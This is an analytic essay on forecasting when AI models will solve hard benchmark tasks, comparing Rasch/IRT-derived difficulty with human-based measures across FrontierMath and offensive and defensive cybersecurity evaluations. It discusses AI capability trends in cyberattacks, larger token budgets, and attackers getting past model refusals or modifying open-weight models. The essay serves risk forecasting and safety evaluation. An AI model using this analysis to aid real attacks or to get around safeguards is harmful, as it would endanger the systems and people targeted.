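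These errors, which nobody could have corrected for before the review, probably made Tier 4 look harder than it was. If all 19 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect model would have scored 62%, and a model would have needed to solve 81% of the sound problems to score 50%. Fitting an S-curve that rises to 100% would then put the difficulty about 7 points too high and the forecast about half a year too late. The true effect was probably smaller, because models may have answered some of the 19 correctly.

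The corrections also make the jump from 38% to 88% look larger than the improvement in the models. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems. If it solved the same 18 and all 12 repaired problems, it would get 30 out of 41, or 73%. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41, or 88%. So the corrections could account for up to 35 of the 50 percentage points, and at least 15 must come from a stronger model, a better set-up or luck. Scores for both models on the corrected set would show how much of the jump came from the corrections.

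Leaked problems are a less likely explanation. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. But Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved only 25% of those 28, compared with 55% of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. On the corrected set, Astra missed at most one problem, so it must have solved nearly all the problems that OpenAI had never seen.

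People who forecast the score without a formula also expected slower progress. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* let traders bet on the highest score by the end of 2026, including scores on a corrected version of comparable difficulty. At one point, traders saw a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more, and their median forecast was between 60% and 70%. With the later difficulty estimate and growth of 13 points a year, the formula gives about 80% for the same date. That is closer to what happened, but the formula used later scores, and the traders may not have known how many of the original problems were faulty.

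## Whether the method predicts when risk-relevant tasks fall

The FrontierMath forecasts can't settle whether machine-derived difficulty is useful, because anyone who reconstructs a forecast afterward already knows which inputs turned out right. A fair test requires researchers to publish machine-derived difficulties before models solve the tasks, turn them into dated forecasts, and compare these with forecasts for the same tasks based on human difficulty, such as expert completion times.

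No published study appears to meet all three requirements, in security or in any other field that matters for AI risk. Pimpale and colleagues published a dated forecast for Cybench, but it extrapolates overall scores and doesn't use the difficulty of individual tasks. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* also covers Cybench. It uses a human-based measure called the "hacking horizon", which is how long a team of five top professionals would need for tasks that an AI solves half the time. Nobody seems to have made a forecast from machine-derived difficulty to compare with it.

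### Machine-derived difficulties in security

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 apply IRT to defensive security tasks. In both, an agent has to find and repair weaknesses in a code base without any hint about what or where they are.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) planted weaknesses in real open-source projects to create 250 tasks, and ran eleven agents four times on each. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a success rate of 67%. A Rasch model fitted to all the results places 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) above the strongest agent's ability, meaning that agent has a less than 50% chance of repairing each one.

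No agent repaired 20 of the 250 tasks, so the results give only a lower bound on their difficulty. The most useful tasks for a forecaster are the roughly 46 others whose estimated difficulty is above the strongest agent's ability but which some agent has repaired at least once.

When every agent attempts every task equally often, a task's Rasch difficulty depends only on its total number of passes, so we can use that total to estimate how far the task is above the frontier. On the task of median difficulty, the fitted chance of success is 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. The top group's ability is therefore about 0.8 points above the middle group's and 1.5 above the lowest group's. The last column of the table assumes an invented rate of progress, 1.5 points a year for the best agents.

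| Passes in 44 attempts | Points above the top agents | Top agents' chance of success | Time until even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 37% | 4 months |
| 4 | 1.7 | 16% | 13 months |
| 1 | 3.1 | 4% | 25 months |
| 0 | more than 2.0 | less than 12% | more than 16 months |

A forecaster could publish dates like these now and score them as new agents come out. But CWE-bench has results only for recent agents, so it doesn't show how fast ability rises on its scale. To estimate that rate, someone would have to run older agents on the same tasks or wait for results from newer ones.

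The dates would also be too late as estimates of when the first agent will succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and Astra repaired 17 that Opus never did. The best single agent repaired 198 tasks at least once, while the three leading agents together repaired 226. A Rasch model gives each agent one ability, so it can rate a task's difficulty above the ability of every leading agent even if one of them repairs it every time.

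Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues released 100 of the tasks with every agent's results, so anyone can estimate their difficulty. The reference repairs are public too, so future models may train on them. The other 150 tasks, which are private, would give a cleaner test, but only the benchmark's makers could publish their difficulty.

In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write the second benchmark's 353 repair tasks, then tested nine language models, each with two scaffolds. The best combination of model and scaffold fully repaired 28% of the tasks.

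They fitted a two-parameter model with a single ability per agent and compared it with the simpler Rasch model and with a model that added separate strengths for each programming language and each category of weakness. The agents' rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 with the original. A single ability therefore seems good enough for ranking agents overall, but it may be too crude for predicting when a particular task will be solved. For example, an agent that is good at Rust and bad at memory errors can have an average overall score, and a forecast for one Rust task based on that score could be wrong.

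Luo and colleagues also nearly met the first requirement of a fair test. They estimated task difficulties from six of the language models, kept those difficulties fixed, and then tested the other three models. By choosing each task to suit the agent's estimated ability, they could measure a new agent to a set precision with 140 tasks, compared with 181 chosen at random. A fixed difficulty scale can measure agents whose results were not used to build it, which any forecast requires. But the three new models came from the same period as the other six, and the researchers checked only their overall abilities, so the test provides little evidence about which unsolved tasks a stronger future agent will solve.

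In another experiment, the researchers planned each task's difficulty before any model had tried it. They built 30 sets of three tasks, each with an easy, a medium and a hard task. Tasks in a set had the same type of weakness and the same kind of software, but differed in features such as the amount of code and the number of weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol fully repaired 44% of the easy tasks, 27% of the medium ones and 13% of the hard ones. In 73% of the sets, the order of difficulty matched the plan, which would happen about 17% of the time by chance. This is encouraging for forecasts of new tasks, although the experiment involved only one model and five attempts per task.

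The two benchmarks are hard to combine because GLM-5.3 is the only language model that was tested on both. They also measure a skill that lowers risk as it improves. For attack skills, the closest equivalents are Liu and colleagues' IRT fit to Cybench and four other benchmarks, and Epoch AI's Cyber index, which rates whole benchmarks.

### Forecasts based on human difficulty

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security capabilities, has experts design its challenges and sorts them into easy, medium and hard. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models' success rate on hard challenges stayed near zero until mid-2025 and rose to about 60% by late autumn.

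The experts got the order right, since models improved on the easy and medium challenges first. But the tiers didn't predict when the hard ones would follow or how suddenly. If "near zero" means 2%, the log-odds rose by 4.3 in roughly half a year. Given the slope estimated for FrontierMath Tier 4 and the general growth in ability, we would expect a rise of about 1.3. A steeper slope could explain some of the difference. Irregular also changed the scaffolds between measurements, so better models weren't the only cause.

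Human completion times give a finer scale than three tiers. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) describes a June 2025 estimate that applied METR's method to five security benchmarks. The best models had a 50% time horizon of 6 minutes, and the horizon was doubling about every five months. Peters had relied heavily on AI to estimate the human times and planned to bring in professionals.

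Ten professionals helped Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, calibrate the human times for its 291 tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, both released in February 2026. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for models since 2024.

Extending Peters's trend by eight months, to February 2026, gives a horizon of about 18 minutes. Lyptus's estimate is ten times as long. Progress can't explain most of this gap, since going from 6 minutes to 3 hours in eight months would require a doubling every 1.6 months, far faster than either trend. The tasks, the test conditions and the human times also changed. In a discussion of *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), Peters accepted that first-solve times, the main anchor for the other estimates,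 had probably pulled the horizons down. Revising the human times can therefore change a forecast by years, even when the models' results stay the same.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two estimates of the horizon's doubling time, 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't present either trend as a prediction, but a forecaster who used either one would have underestimated both models.

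Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. That horizon would grow to eight hours in 39 months at the slower rate and in 23 months at the faster one. By May 2026, about eight months after the release, Mythos Preview was passing all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Both forecasts would therefore have been more than a year too late, although six tasks are too few to measure a horizon and another model may have been ahead of Sonnet 4.5 at the start.

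Machine-derived difficulty would have corrected this error only if the long tasks were easier for models than their length suggests. AISI notes that models easily complete some tasks that people find hard, and results for individual tasks from November 2025 could have shown whether the six long tasks were among them. If the error came from faster growth in models' ability, a forecast from machine-derived difficulty would also have been late, as it was for FrontierMath.

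Lyptus's data may allow the most direct comparison of the two approaches. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, all of it is public. Clark lists 15 models, from GPT-2 to four released in 2026. If the data include each model's result on each task, a researcher could:

1. Hide the results of the four models from 2026.
2. Fit a Rasch model to the other eleven.
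3. Use the Rasch difficulties to predict which tasks the hidden models pass.
4. Make the same prediction from the expert times.
5. Compare both with the hidden results.

This would be a backtest, so it wouldn't replace forecasts published in advance. It would also have to treat the tasks that none of the eleven models solved separately, because only the expert times can rank them.

### Cybench tasks in order of first-solve time

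Some estimates of AI risk already depend on the order in which models solve tasks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack and estimate how much AI adds to the expected damage. They rank Cybench's 40 tasks by first-solve time and measure an AI's overall capability by the hardest task it can solve. This works only if an AI that solves a task also solves nearly all the tasks with shorter first-solve times.

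*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends the assumption by arguing that language models rarely solve a task with a long first-solve time while failing shorter ones. It cites early results in which models working without guidance solved no task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes. Those models solved only a few of the easiest tasks, so their results could hardly show whether the order holds for the rest. According to Irregular, the best reported Cybench score was 82% by November 2025, so models should now have solved enough tasks to check the order across most of the list.

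The check would compare the order of first-solve times with the order of Rasch difficulties. Liu and colleagues' result on Cybench suggests that the two orders partly match. Their R² of 0.45 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67. At that correlation, roughly a quarter of task pairs would be in opposite orders. Noise in both measures accounts for some of these reversals. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that first-solve time is noisy, for example because a tedious task can take a long time without being difficult.

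Reversals can distort experts' risk estimates. In the *Mapping* study, experts estimated the chance that someone succeeds in developing malware, assuming that a particular Cybench task is the hardest an AI can reliably solve. If an AI solves a ten-hour task but fails several one-hour tasks, an estimate based on the ten-hour task will probably overstate the risk. Ranking tasks by machine-derived difficulty would reduce this error for tasks that models have solved. First-solve time has the advantage of also being available for tasks that no model has solved.

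Murray and colleagues' other benchmark, BountyBench, has no reliable human measure of difficulty. Language models rank its tasks in four ways, the researchers combine the rankings, and a security expert checks part of the result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes this procedure for any benchmark without a natural measure of difficulty. Language models' ratings of exam questions poorly predicted the models' own mistakes, which is a reason to prefer a response matrix where one exists. But the best BountyBench score that Murray and colleagues cite is 12.5%, so a response matrix would give only a lower bound on the difficulty of most of its tasks.

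### Larger budgets

Testers usually limit the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model can read and write during an attempt, but an attacker doesn't have to accept that limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments with Irregular in which the limit was much higher than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by a roughly constant number of percentage points.

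Lyptus found a similar effect. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. The increase equals 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress on Lyptus's trend since 2024.

AISI found that a larger budget helps newer models more than older ones, so a growth rate measured under a fixed cap is too low for attackers with larger budgets. A larger budget should also make tasks that need long attempts easier relative to tasks that a model either solves quickly or not at all, which can change the order of difficulty. Machine-derived difficulty would be unaffected if a larger budget helped every model equally on every task, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

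A forecast therefore has to specify a budget. AISI caps its horizon tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable over time, and says the cap understates what they can do. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Larger budgets are affordable, since the average attempt at 50 million tokens cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60. CWE-bench's limit of one hour per attempt may also understate what agents can do, so existing models might solve some of the 66 tasks rated above the strongest agent's ability if they had more time.

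### Refusals that look like inability

Models sometimes decline security work because of their safety training or a filter. CWE-bench counts an attempt as a failure if the model's provider declines the request. If an agent could repair 80% of some group of tasks but the provider declined a quarter of the requests, the agent's measured success rate would be 60%, and its estimated ability would be one point too low. At the growth rate assumed for the CWE-bench table, one point is eight months of progress.

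Refusals distort difficulty estimates more when they are concentrated on certain tasks. Those tasks would look hard for the models that refuse them, even though a version without the filter might solve them immediately. GPT-6 Astra's results on CWE-bench fit this explanation. It passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, more than any other agent, but failed all four on 68, compared with 52 for Claude Opus 5.5. A very consistent agent would produce the same pattern even without refusals, so we would need refusal counts for each task to tell the difference.

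Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying a model whose weights are public. Task difficulty estimates for such a risk model should come from tests in which the AI doesn't refuse. Otherwise the forecast mixes the date when an AI becomes able to do a task with the date when someone gets past its refusals.

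### Long chains of steps

Most of the tasks with difficulty estimates are much smaller than a complete attack. If an attack has 32 independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the whole attack 19% of the time, and one that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes it 52% of the time. A small gain on each step can therefore produce a much larger gain on the whole attack, which a forecast for the steps alone would not show.

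AISI's range "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack, can be used to check this calculation. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the average number of steps that models completed up to February 2026, and AISI later added results for Claude Mythos Preview. For each average, the table shows the success rate per step that would produce it and the resulting chance of completing all 32 steps, assuming that the steps are equally hard and independent and that an attempt ends at the first failure.

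| Model | Average steps completed | Implied success per step | Implied chance of finishing | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 10 million tokens | 1.7 | 63.0% | almost zero | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10 million tokens | 9.8 | 91.2% | 5% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6, later comparison | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The models completed the whole attack less often than they would if its steps were equally hard and independent. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference for each model. A few much harder steps late in the attack could also explain it, because models would often get far and then stop. If so, the difficulty of the whole attack depends mainly on its hardest steps, and a forecaster needs a separate difficulty estimate for each of them.

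The calculated chance of finishing the attack also depends on how finely it is divided. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones. A 95% success rate at each milestone would give a 63% chance of finishing, compared with 19% if the same rate applied to each step. Success rates for milestones and steps have to be measured, since neither follows from a general figure such as "95% reliable".

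Partial scores gave some warning. In February 2026 no model had finished the range, but the best attempt had completed 22 steps. Mythos Preview finished the range within a few months, and AISI reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. How long the range takes a human is less certain than these scores, since AISI put it at 14 hours in the first report and 20 in the later one.

### From a solved task to harm

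The range has no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI doesn't claim that a model that finishes the range could attack a well-defended organization. Even a correct forecast for the range wouldn't establish when models could do that.

Murray and colleagues try to link task difficulty to risk using expert judgment. They calculate expected damage from how many attackers there are, how often each one attacks, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much harm it does. Nine security experts estimated how these numbers would change for one kind of attack as AI solved harder benchmark tasks. Their estimates varied more for harder tasks, so the link between difficulty and risk is least certain for the tasks that models have not yet solved.

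Risk also depends on what people can do with AI, which can change faster than a benchmark of AI working alone would suggest. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which novices and technically skilled people attempted security challenges using chatbots from August 2025. They found the harder challenges very difficult, even with eight hours. RAND reports that people without security expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents. Better models account for part of this change, and the move from chatbots to agents may account for much of the rest. RAND also points out that testing only attacks leaves out how much AI helps defenders, which CWE-bench and SecProbe measure.

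### Hazardous biology and AI research

No one appears to have calibrated hazardous-biology tasks with IRT. The eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated measure behaviour, so their difficulties don't show how much a model could help someone who got past its refusals. Calibrating biological capabilities would require many models and many tasks, and laboratory tasks are slow and expensive to test. Researchers may also have good reasons to keep results on individual tasks private, which would prevent outsiders from checking the forecasts.

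Existing studies cover only part of AI research. Liu and colleagues' IRT fit includes the machine-learning competitions of MLE-bench, and Pimpale and colleagues made a dated forecast for RE-Bench. Both benchmarks have clear scores that a computer can calculate. Neither includes open-ended work such as choosing a research question or designing a new evaluation. For a month-long project of this kind, a forecaster currently has no difficulty estimate based on machine performance and would usually also have to guess how long the project would take a person.
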